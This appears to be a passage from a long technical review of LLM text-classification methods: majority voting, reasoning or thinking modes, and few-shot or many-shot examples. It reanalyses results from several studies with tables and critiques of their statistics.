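The more complex strategies were less predictable. Tree of thought cut GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0, but it gave Qwen3-8B its best scores on irony and sarcasm. Bagging of cues, which also uses voting, scored highest on TREC-QC for four of the five large models, though it beat self-consistency by only 0.01 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

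Differences of a point or so in these tables could easily be chance. TREC-QC has 500 test questions, so one point of accuracy is five questions. The paper lists 7,600 test articles for AG News but labels the results as coming from a subset, probably of about 500. (GPT-5.2's direct answers used some 39,000 tokens in all, which would be five per article if there were 7,600.)

Some of the small standard deviations between runs that Guo and colleagues take as a sign of voting's stability are also doubtful. GPT-5.2's standard deviation for voting is exactly 0.00 on all five datasets, as are those for its tree and graph searches. Five separate runs at temperature 0.9 would almost certainly differ on at least one tweet, so these figures probably come from a single run.

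The direct answers were sampled at temperature 0.9. Greedy decoding would probably have scored slightly higher, so the comparison slightly favours reasoning and voting.

### Do subjective tasks gain more?

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning strategies, including voting, help more on subjective tasks. The average effects, in points of macro-F1, only partly support this conclusion. The last two columns leave out Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose direct answers on irony and sarcasm were exceptionally poor.

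| Dataset | Reasoning, nine models | Voting, nine models | Reasoning, seven models | Voting, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| TREC-QC | −2.2 | +2.6 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SST-2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Irony | +3.4 | +1.7 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| Sarcasm | +4.1 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +2.0 |

The claim that reasoning helps depends entirely on two small models. Across the other seven models, a single chain of thought lowered the average score on all three subjective datasets. The evidence for voting is somewhat stronger, since it added about 2 points on irony and sarcasm with or without the two small models. But the other seven models' gain on TREC-QC came from Llama-3.1-8B regaining points it had lost with reasoning.

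Even so, subjectivity may not be the reason. The paper classifies sentiment and irony as equally subjective, yet voting added less than a point on the sentiment dataset SST-2, where every model already scored above 90. Most models scored lowest on the irony and sarcasm datasets, so they had the most room to improve there.

Label bias explains much of the largest jumps. According to *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024), the iSarcasmEval test set has 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 non-sarcastic ones, so a classifier that always answered "not sarcastic" would score 85.7% on accuracy and 46.2% on macro-F1. Gemma-3-4B's direct answers scored 28.6% on both measures. Given the class sizes, those scores imply that the model correctly labeled nearly every sarcastic tweet but also labeled about 1,000 of the 1,200 non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic.

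The same calculation gives approximate false alarms for other models and methods:

| Sincere tweets called sarcastic, out of 1,200 | Direct | One chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 610 | 610 | 500 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,000 | 690 | 850 |
| Qwen3-8B | 950 | 550 | 390 |

Most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B came from calling fewer sincere tweets sarcastic. It also missed more of the sarcastic ones, as recall fell from nearly 100% to about 82%. Reasoning and voting may have helped it tell the two apart, or they may have only made it less likely to answer "sarcastic". Requiring a higher label probability for that answer would also make it less frequent and would take far less compute, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. They found that four worked examples, with no reasoning, raised Qwen3-8B's score on irony from 44.0 to 60.7.

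The table also shows that voting had opposite effects on two similar models. With one chain, GPT-4o-mini labeled 51% of sincere tweets sarcastic and Gemma-3-4B labeled 57% sarcastic. Voting lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to about 41% and raised Gemma-3-4B's to about 70%. The binomial formula would predict this if GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly on tweets it usually got right, and Gemma-3-4B's were mostly on tweets it usually got wrong.

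Relative gains look larger when the baseline is low. The paper reports a 112% improvement for Qwen3-8B on sarcasm with tree of thought, but the model started from a macro-F1 of 32.0, well below the 46.2 scored by giving the same answer every time. That constant answer is 85.7% accurate, and no model matched it by voting. GPT-5.2 came closest, at 83.7%.

### What the votes cost

Guo and colleagues propose two measures of efficiency. Absolute efficiency is macro-F1 divided by the total number of tokens used on the test set. Marginal efficiency compares a strategy *s* with direct answering:

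$$ME_s = \frac{F1_s - F1_0}{T_s - T_0} \times 10^3$$

where *F1*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>0</sub> are the macro-F1 and token total for direct answering. The tables in the paper use a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> instead of 10<sup>3</sup>. With F1 written as a fraction, this makes the result easy to read, as percentage points gained per million extra tokens. Voting scored 3.2 for GPT-4o-mini on sarcasm and −3.5 on TREC-QC.

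Direct answering had the highest absolute efficiency for every large model on every dataset, and in 18 of 20 cases for the small ones. This was almost inevitable, because a classifier with a macro-F1 of 80 can improve it by at most a quarter, so any strategy that uses twice as many tokens must be less efficient. Marginal efficiency is more useful, but a negative value can mean that a strategy did either worse with more tokens or better with fewer. The token totals also cover the whole test set, so the same gain with the same number of tokens per tweet gives a lower efficiency on a larger dataset.

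For separating the effect of the vote, the underlying figures are more informative. These are averages over the five datasets, with tokens per run in thousands:

| Strategy | GPT-5.2 tokens | GPT-5.2 macro-F1 | Qwen3-8B tokens | Qwen3-8B macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 82 | 87.3 | 72 | 65.8 |
| One chain of thought | 170 | 87.1 | 124 | 73.9 |
| Self-consistency | 1,058 | 87.7 | 582 | 78.0 |
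| Tree of thought | 1,405 | 88.0 | 2,192 | 69.4 |
| Long chain of thought | 299 | 89.0 | 278 | 78.3 |

A single reasoning chain raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.1 points and used about 52,000 extra tokens. Voting added another 4.1 points with 458,000 more tokens, or about 9 points per million tokens. For GPT-5.2, voting added 0.6 points with 888,000 tokens, or about 0.7 points per million. For both models, one long chain did at least as well as voting and used less than half the tokens.

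These ratios are rough because the token counts look inconsistent. The paper says they include the input, but Kimi-K2's total for direct answering on TREC-QC works out at 14 tokens per question, fewer than the instruction alone would need, while GPT-5.2's works out at 105. Efficiency comparisons between models are therefore unreliable, and where the input is missing, the ratios overstate how many tokens reasoning uses relative to direct answering.

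### Annotation, moderation and medicine in 2026

A vote can change a label only when repeated runs disagree, and in annotation work they often agree. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) used majority votes over three runs to label claims in hateful and non-hateful posts. Even the least consistent models gave the same label all three times for 78% of the hateful cases and 71% of the non-hateful ones. When three runs split two to one, a run picked at random differs from the majority a third of the time. So even for these models, voting would have changed only about 7% to 10% of the labels from a single run, and some of those changes would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

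Medical questions leave more room for improvement, but the results are mixed. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases and sampled 20 answers per case at temperature 1. The three newer models had their reasoning settings turned on. The number of correct answers changed as follows:

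| Model | First answer | 5 votes | 10 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

Only the change for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 48.9% to 55.3%, was statistically significant. That gain is six cases, and the baseline uses one randomly drawn answer per case, so unlucky draws could explain part of it. The average accuracy of all 20 answers would have been a steadier baseline.

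*Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad et al., 2026) tested voting on dementia screening, a binary classification task, using three open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a transcript of someone describing a picture, along with worked examples whose reasoning came from a larger model, and answered five times. Voting changed F1 only slightly and sometimes lowered it. Half of these tests used temperature 0, where repeated answers are almost identical and voting can have little effect. The test set included only 71 people.

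Voting looks even less promising for medical coding, in which a model assigns standard diagnosis codes to hospital notes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) found that the best prompting method for Qwen3-4B reached a micro-F1 (F1 computed over all code assignments together) of 18.2 on 50 common codes. Fine-tuning raised the score to 72.6. Voting only selects the answers a model already gives most often, so it is unlikely to produce a gain that large.

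Several other annotation studies report better results from a different kind of voting. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful election posts, combined votes from different models, while *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) combined answers to differently worded prompts. Their gains therefore don't show that repeating the same prompt on one model helps.

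### Why science agents gained about 20 points

Voting can add far more when each answer follows a long series of actions. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) tested agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results over several steps, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, SeqQA, was about DNA sequences, and the agent could use software to design and annotate them. The second, LitQA2, required the agent to find a passage in the scientific literature.

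Majority voting over up to 32 runs raised accuracy by about 20 points on both sets, with most of the gain coming from the first four runs. On SeqQA, increasing the number of runs per question from 32 to 945 raised the accuracy of a small agent based on Llama-3.1-8B only from 86% to 89%.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that agents benefit more because their runs vary more than single completions do. A SeqQA question took 7 to 10 model calls, and each choice of tool or search term affects every later step. If an unlucky search causes an error in one run, the next run may well avoid that error or make a different one, so wrong answers are less likely to agree. A sentiment classifier processes the same short text every time and has fewer ways to reach a different answer.

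On SeqQA, a model without tools gained only about 10 points from voting, which supports this explanation. But that model also started from a much lower accuracy, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

Part of the gain probably comes simply from dropping runs that ended without an answer or with the agent reporting that it was unsure, which the team did before counting votes. Suppose an agent is right in 60% of runs, wrong in 25% and gives no answer in 15%. If a missing answer counts as an error, a single run scores 60%. Among the runs that give an answer, 71% are right, even before voting corrects any errors. A classifier that always returns a label can't gain this way.

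Long runs do not guarantee a large gain either. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs added 0 to 2 points for four agents. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the agents, but it left around four in ten tasks unanswered. The small number of votes probably doesn't explain the difference from *Aviary*, where most of the gain had also come by the fourth run.

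## Does reasoning before the label help?

In some of the results above, reasoning lowered accuracy and voting only recovered the loss. On most everyday classification tasks, reasoning raises or lowers accuracy by only a percentage point or two. It helps more when the model must choose among many similar emotions, and most when the task requires tracking intermediate results.

### Where chains of thought helped before 2025

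Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, including text classification and judging whether one text follows from another, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

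The team also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. To find out why, they had models write a formal plan for each mathematics or logic problem. The model then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a program such as a Python interpreter. Having a plan explained little of the gain, while working through it helped much more and using a program usually helped more still. A chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model carry out steps and record the results, which is rarely necessary for deciding whether a reviewer liked a film.

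These models reasoned only because a prompt told them to. Models trained to reason at length might have gained where they did not.

### 504 configurations of sentiment analysis

*Task Complexity Matters* (Donghao Huang and Zhaoxia Wang, February 2026) tested such models on IMDB film reviews with two labels, Amazon product reviews with five (from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive"), and GoEmotions social media comments with 27 emotions. Prompts contained 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 examples. The study covered 504 configurations, from 12 pairs of models or modes, three datasets and seven prompt sizes. The models came from seven families released in 2024 and 2025.

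Five of the pairs match a reasoning model with the model it was built from. DeepSeek made four of these reasoning models by distillation, training existing Llama and Qwen2.5 models on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The fifth is the full DeepSeek-R1, paired with DeepSeek-V3. The two models in each pair therefore have different weights.

The table gives the reasoning model's F1 minus the base model's, first with no examples and then with each model's best number of examples:

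| Reasoning model (base model) | 2 labels | 5 labels | 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | −5.3 / −2.1 | −8.9 / −6.2 | −6.9 / −1.1 |
| R1-14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | −1.5 / −1.6 | −12.8 / −8.0 | −3.9 / −0.9 |
| R1-32B (Qwen2.5-32B) | −1.8 / −1.3 | +5.2 / −3.9 | +0.7 / +3.2 |
| R1-70B (Llama-3.3-70B) | −0.9 / −1.3 | −18.4 / −12.7 | −4.6 / +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-V3) | −19.9 / 0.0 | −3.3 / +4.8 | +3.7 / +3.8 |
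| Average | −5.9 / −1.3 | −7.6 / −5.2 | −2.2 / +2.0 |

The other seven pairs are the cleaner test, with thinking mode on and off in the same model. Here are the scores with thinking on minus those with it off:

| Model | 2 labels | 5 labels | 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3-2B | +0.1 / +0.1 | −10.2 / −10.2 | −6.1 / −3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 / +0.2 | −6.0 / +0.4 | +1.1 / +0.6 |
| Granite 3.3-8B | −0.9 / −2.2 | −2.5 / −4.3 | +2.8 / +2.2 |
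| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 / −0.5 | +6.8 / +0.3 | +2.6 / +3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 / +0.5 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +6.5 / +6.6 |
| Magistral-24B | +2.1 / −0.5 | +12.2 / −0.9 | +16.0 / +8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 / 0.0 | −0.7 / −6.8 | +6.9 / +6.2 |
| Average | +0.5 / −0.3 | +0.5 / −3.0 | +4.3 / +3.4 |

The paper reports that reasoning lowers scores by up to 19.9 points on binary sentiment and raises them by up to 16.0 points with 27 labels. The loss comes from comparing two different models, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, while the gain comes from switching on thinking mode in Magistral. When each model was tested without examples, with thinking mode on and off, thinking mode raised the binary score for five of seven models and lowered it by at most 0.9 points. The film test set has about 435 reviews, so half a point is about two reviews. Thinking mode therefore made almost no difference on this task, much as Guo and colleagues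 found for prompted reasoning on two-label film sentences.

The gain with 27 labels is better supported, though 16.0 points overstates it. Magistral scored only 22.0 with thinking off, the lowest of the seven models, so it had the most room to improve. The other six gained 2.3 points on average. The best evidence is that Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B gained 6 to 7 points both with and without examples. With 600 test comments, gains of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance.

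The averages in the tables don't support the claim in *Task Complexity Matters* that the number of labels explains the pattern and that the relationship is monotonic. Reasoning did worst on the five-label dataset in three of the four sets of averages, and in the fourth it did about equally well on two labels and five. The Amazon reviews may be difficult because the line between "positive" and "strongly positive" is hard to place. A model can learn where that line falls from examples but not by reasoning about a single review.

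### Was the 19.9-point loss a formatting problem?

With no examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 on the binary reviews, while its distilled 8B version scored 92.2. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) reports that the full model reached 99.31% accuracy with five examples, which works out to three errors. Since it made so few errors after only five examples, it could presumably already tell good reviews from bad ones without them.

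The prompt asked for a rating on a "2-point scale", in a JSON object (a structured text format) that also contained an explanation. Without examples, which show the exact form of the answer, R1 might have replied with a number, used a label such as "mixed", or formatted the object incorrectly. Even if all R1's usable answers were right, failing to give one for about 36% of the positive reviews would lower F1 to 78.

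The pooled results suggest that other configurations failed too. The 84 configurations without reasoning averaged 91.5 on the binary task, with a standard deviation of 20.8, although their best scores were nearly all above 97. About six configurations scoring near 15 would explain both the average and the spread. The 84 with reasoning averaged 86.7, with a standard deviation of 25.7, which about twelve scoring near 20 would explain. Scores that low on a two-label task suggest unusable output, or one label given to nearly everything. The 4.8-point average advantage for models without reasoning therefore probably depends on how many configurations failed in this way. The paper's scores can't confirm this because its metrics don't separate wrong labels from missing ones.

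Format alone can lower accuracy substantially. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave yes/no questions to three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off. The models averaged 83.9% when asked to answer without any reasoning, but 74.7% when the researchers instead started the answer for them with "The answer is" and an open box for the label. Almost none of the answers in the first condition contained visible reasoning, so a loss of reasoning can't explain the drop.

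### Examples and waiting time

Examples narrowed most of the gaps between distilled models and their bases, and they also helped models that were not thinking. These are the average scores for the seven models with a thinking switch:

| Setting | 2 labels | 5 labels | 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no examples | 96.7 | 73.3 | 32.5 |
| Thinking on, no examples | 97.1 | 73.8 | 36.7 |
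| Thinking off, best number of examples | 97.9 | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Thinking on, best number of examples | 97.5 | 80.2 | 41.7 |

On all three datasets, prompts with examples and no thinking scored higher than prompts with thinking and no examples. On the five-label set, adding examples with thinking off raised the score by 9.5 points, while thinking alone raised it by 0.5. The comparison somewhat favours examples, because each model's prompt size was chosen by its score on the test set.

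Thinking mode also made each answer slower. Without examples in the prompt, answers took 2.5 to 12.2 times as long with two labels, 1.8 to 20.0 times as long with five, and 5.3 to 25.7 times as long with 27. The highest ratio was 54.4, for Magistral on the emotions task with examples, but some of the ratios with examples compare prompts of different lengths.

Without examples in the prompt, the distilled models took 2.4 to 8.1 times as long as their base models. DeepSeek-R1 took 1.1 to 20.9 times as long as V3, but both ran on DeepSeek's own service, where speed probably varies with demand. In Huang and Wang's earlier tests, R1's average time per Amazon review rose from 8.6 seconds with 40 examples to 26.8 seconds with 50.

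### The over-deliberation explanation

After reading model outputs, Huang and Wang proposed in *Task Complexity Matters* that reasoning hurts simple tasks because the model over-deliberates. A thinking model looks for evidence on both sides even when a review is plainly positive, and writing about a small fault occasionally changes its label. When the model has to choose among 27 emotions, the same weighing of evidence can help it separate "annoyance" from "anger".

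Take an invented film review:

> A joy from start to finish. The subplot about the neighbour drags a little. I've already seen it twice.

Suppose direct answering gives "positive" a probability of 0.97. When the model reasons first, one path in five focuses on the slow subplot, and 30% of those paths end in "negative", compared with 1% of the others. The probability of "positive" falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.93. A single chain is slightly less accurate than a direct answer, but a vote across chains would almost always return the right label. Self-consistency can therefore correct over-deliberation if it flips labels only occasionally.

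Huang and Wang describe a real review that is harder to interpret. The reviewer praised a memory card's size and price, wrote "Got duped" on finding that the sale price was the normal one, and then praised the card again. The dataset label is "strongly positive". GPT-4o labeled the review "positive", while DeepSeek-R1 labeled it "negative" after reasoning that weighed the praise against the feeling of deception. R1 may have given one complaint too much weight. But a human reader might also hesitate to call this review strongly positive, so the disagreement may be partly due to a questionable dataset label.

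The possible explanations predict different kinds of errors:

| Explanation | What the errors look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Format failure | Missing labels, or labels not on the list | Count them, or allow only permitted labels |
| Label noise | Reasonable readings of texts that divide annotators | Have new annotators label the disputed texts |
| Over-deliberation | Valid labels that change after a minor point | Delete that point from the reasoning and have the model finish again |

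*Task Complexity Matters* reports none of these tests. Most models it compared did slightly better on binary sentiment with thinking on than off, which also suggests that over-deliberation does little harm on that task.

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) allows a partial check on label noise. It used 4,845 financial news sentences, each labeled positive, negative or neutral by five to eight annotators. On sentences where every annotator agreed, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 89.0 when it answered directly and 77.6 after a short chain of thought. On the most disputed sentences, the scores were 55.2 and 50.4. Random label noise should affect scores most where annotators disagree, but reasoning lowered the score more where they were unanimous. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with short chains of thought but the reverse with long ones.

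The errors don't look much like over-deliberation either. Weighing both sides should make a model choose "neutral" more often, but GPT-4.1 chose it for 45.7% of sentences when answering directly and 33.0% after a short chain of thought, although 59.3% were actually neutral. Another model, o3-mini, treated a company's presence in a few American towns as a sign of growth.

Some disagreements between the model and the annotators came from the labelling convention. Annotators generally marked even a 1% rise in sales as positive, while longer reasoning chains sometimes led the model to treat so small a rise as insignificant, which Vamvourellis and Mehta call economically sound. Careful reasoning can therefore lead to a different label even when the annotators were unanimous.

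The prompt may account for about half the loss. In another condition, the models gave the label first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. GPT-4.1 still fell from 89.0 to 83.0 on the unanimous sentences. GPT-4o fell from 89.5 to 86.5 in this condition, compared with 84.1 when it used a short reasoning chain.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that scores fell as outputs grew longer. With long chains, GPT-4.1 scored 82.0 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest outputs and 49.0 on the fifth with the longest. They see this as a sign of overthinking, but harder sentences probably lead to longer reasoning. Direct-answer scores for the same groups would help separate the effect of overthinking from that of sentence difficulty, but the paper doesn't give them.

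### Tests on 2026 models

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, with four examples in the prompt. The correct answers are certain, so label noise can't explain the results. Qwen3.6-27B was right on 95.2% of the strings with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. All its thinking-mode answers were in a valid format, so the roughly 53 extra errors were wrong labels. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes. The Qwen result is clearer evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy than the sentiment results are, even though Sprague and colleagues found the largest gains from reasoning on symbolic tasks like this one.

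Models still reason in some of their visible answers when thinking mode is off, and how often they do so depends on the task, which complicates these comparisons. Lei and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. With thinking off, they found explicit reasoning in 5% of answers to yes/no questions and 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning cut these figures to 0.1% and 5%.

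For the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that instruction did not change average accuracy on yes/no questions, but it lowered accuracy by 5 points on multiple-choice questions and 12 points on open-ended mathematics. Treating "thinking off" as direct answering in a multiple-choice test may therefore understate what reasoning adds.

Reasoning also had almost no effect on accuracy when models predicted how individual people answer survey questions. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), thinking mode changed accuracy by at most 2 points for Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, but it made each prediction take 21, 5 and 3 times as long, respectively.

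### Where reasoning clearly helps

The largest recent gains come from long inputs where the model has to count or keep its place. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models find the record at a given position in a list, or count the items in a category:

| Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record by position | Qwen | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Find a record by position | Gemma | 26.3% | 78.0% |
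| Count a category | Qwen | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count a category | Gemma | 30.3% | 61.7% |

These tasks don't have a fixed set of labels, but a classifier can face the same problem. For example, if an account counts as "high risk" when it has more than three late payments, a model has to find and count the late payments before it can label the account.

Reasoning may also help when the label depends on comparing documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined multi-document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one. The other 33.9% had no clear explanation. Because the analysis covers only cases where thinking helped, it doesn't show how large the net gain was.

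In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), raising the reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy on 35 difficult tax calculations, and sometimes lowered it, even though the task seems to call for step-by-step work. Models had to apply written rules on tax, housing, immigration or airline baggage to the facts of a case. A typical tax question came with about 6,100 tokens of law.

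The same benchmark has a classification task, in which the model decides whether a claim about someone's taxes follows from the law and the facts. On 30 difficult claims, Kimi K2 Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had a macro-F1 of 68.4, compared with 59.5 for the reasoning model o3. The uncertainty is about 17 points either way, and the models differ in much more than reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning hurts. It also doesn't support the idea that reasoning always helps when the rules are long.

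## What do examples in the prompt add, and does the gain survive reasoning and voting?

Reasoning and voting can use only what the model already knows and what its prompt contains. Labelled examples add information to the prompt. They help most when the model doesn't know the expected answer format or how the people who defined the labels treat borderline cases, and these gains should survive reasoning and voting. When the input alone determines the answer, as in mathematics, worked examples do little for recent models and can lower accuracy.

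### A rule that only an example reveals

Suppose a software company sorts support tickets into "billing" and "access", and this invented ticket arrives:

> You charged me twice for March, and now I can't log in to check.

Both labels fit the ticket. The company sends every ticket from a locked-out customer to "access", whatever else it mentions, but the model can't learn that rule from the ticket or the label names. If 70% of its reasoning paths end in "billing", a single sample is right 30% of the time and a majority vote of nine samples is right only 10% of the time. Longer reasoning doesn't fix this, because the case for "billing" is sensible.

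Now the developer adds an old ticket to the prompt:

> Ticket: My refund hasn't arrived and the site rejects my password. Label: access

If this raises the probability of "access" to 0.8, a majority vote of nine will be right 98% of the time. A written instruction could have the same effect, but only if someone can state the rule. Often the rule exists only as a pattern in past decisions, like the financial annotators' habit of marking even a 1% rise in sales as positive.

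The same example also shows that the answer should be a single lower-case word and that "access" is one of the options. A longer list of examples suggests how common each label is. If eight out of ten are labelled "billing", the model may lean towards "billing" in uncertain cases, which helps if real tickets have the same mix and hurts otherwise.

Early research suggested that models made little use of the labels on the examples in a prompt. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report that Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely lowered accuracy on several classification tasks. Examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format and the kind of input to expect.

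But a model can do without correctly labeled examples only if it can guess what the labels mean from their names. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses classification tests with numbered labels, so the model can learn which class each number stands for only from the examples. The names "billing" and "access" are enough to classify most support tickets, but a few depend on the company's rule. Randomly labeled examples might barely change average accuracy while making the model wrong on those few.

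### Zero to eight examples on news topics

Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on 200 AG News articles with up to eight examples, taking direct answers at temperature 0. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
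| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

A single example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 34 points, but it probably taught the model little about news. Guo and colleagues measured 80.9 for the same model on the same dataset without examples, so most of the errors here were probably answers that the scoring code couldn't parse. Dwivedi and Soni's code at first missed variants such as "Sci/Tech". They later fixed it, but they marked only Llama 3.3 70B's scores as corrected.

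The losses for the two larger Llama models are harder to explain. With one to three examples, at least one of the four topics has no example, which may make a model less likely to choose that label. But with eight examples, enough for two per topic, both models still scored well below their zero-shot results. Each prompt size used one fixed set of examples, sorted by topic, so an unlucky choice or order could also have caused the losses. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant.

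### Order, choice and calibration

Dwivedi and Soni summarise two early studies of how examples affect results. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models, and Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of examples also made results unstable.

Calibration, a remedy from the same period, measures how strongly a prompt favours each label without a real input. The developer replaces the ticket with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the label probabilities. Suppose the model gives "billing" 0.7 and "access" 0.3 for the placeholder, then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real ticket. Dividing the second pair by the first and rescaling gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes to "access". This corrects a general lean towards one label, but it can't supply a rule for particular tickets.

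The order of examples matters less in long prompts, unless they are sorted by label. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Sorting by label did much more harm, lowering accuracy by 25.7 points for a long-context version of Llama 2 given 1,169 examples of customer requests covering 151 intents. Sorting had very little effect in short prompts, so it is a less likely cause of the losses on AG News.

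### From ten examples to thousands

Bertsch and colleagues tested models, mostly of about 7 billion parameters, on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. Accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples on many of the datasets with large label sets. When there are 151 labels, a prompt with 10 examples leaves out most of them, while one with 1,000 has room for six or seven examples of each.

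The model seems to use a long prompt mainly to look up similar cases. When Bertsch and colleagues let each example interact only with its neighbours, but let the new input draw on all of them, accuracy stayed nearly the same. So the model did not need to compare the examples with one another to work out a general rule. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) removed either the most similar or the least similar tenth of the examples. Removing the most similar ones hurt performance clearly more on classification tasks, but on most reasoning tasks the choice made little difference.

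If models classify an input by matching it to similar examples in the prompt, a developer can do part of that matching by retrieving the labelled examples most similar to each input. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages with 77 intents, one example retrieved by word overlap beat one random example by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples the advantage fell to 4.9 points, since a random set of that size usually includes some similar messages. Retrieved examples also differ for every input, so the system can't reuse its processing of them as it can with a fixed set.

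Larger models levelled off sooner. On the 151-intent dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved with the first few hundred examples but gained little from more. They improved partly because they produced fewer labels that weren't on the list.

In more recent work, the useful number of examples also depends on the number of labels. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, most models gained little beyond 16 to 32 examples when the task had two labels, but accuracy was still rising at 128 when it had several. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77 levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per intent, or about 3,900 to 5,400 in total, and varied by 2 to 3% across ten random orderings of the examples.

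Upasani and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in some cases. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, started ahead of the 8B model but lost accuracy at the largest prompt size. Retrieved examples worked best when there were only 77, and random ones kept their accuracy better in longer prompts. Bertsch and colleagues, however, found that retrieval generally stayed ahead. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reports that too many examples lowered some models' accuracy in classifying software requirements. Because of this risk, developers should test several prompt lengths on labelled data.

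### When similar cases are hard to recognise

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, ran a stricter test of learning from examples. They gave models rows of data from fields such as finance and healthcare, without column names or descriptions, so the models could hardly use any background knowledge. Their own model is Qwen2.5-7B with further training on about three million synthetic tables. They compared the language models with two standard statistical methods: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the eight most similar rows. Average accuracy was as follows:

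| Examples | o3-mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| 32 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| 128 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

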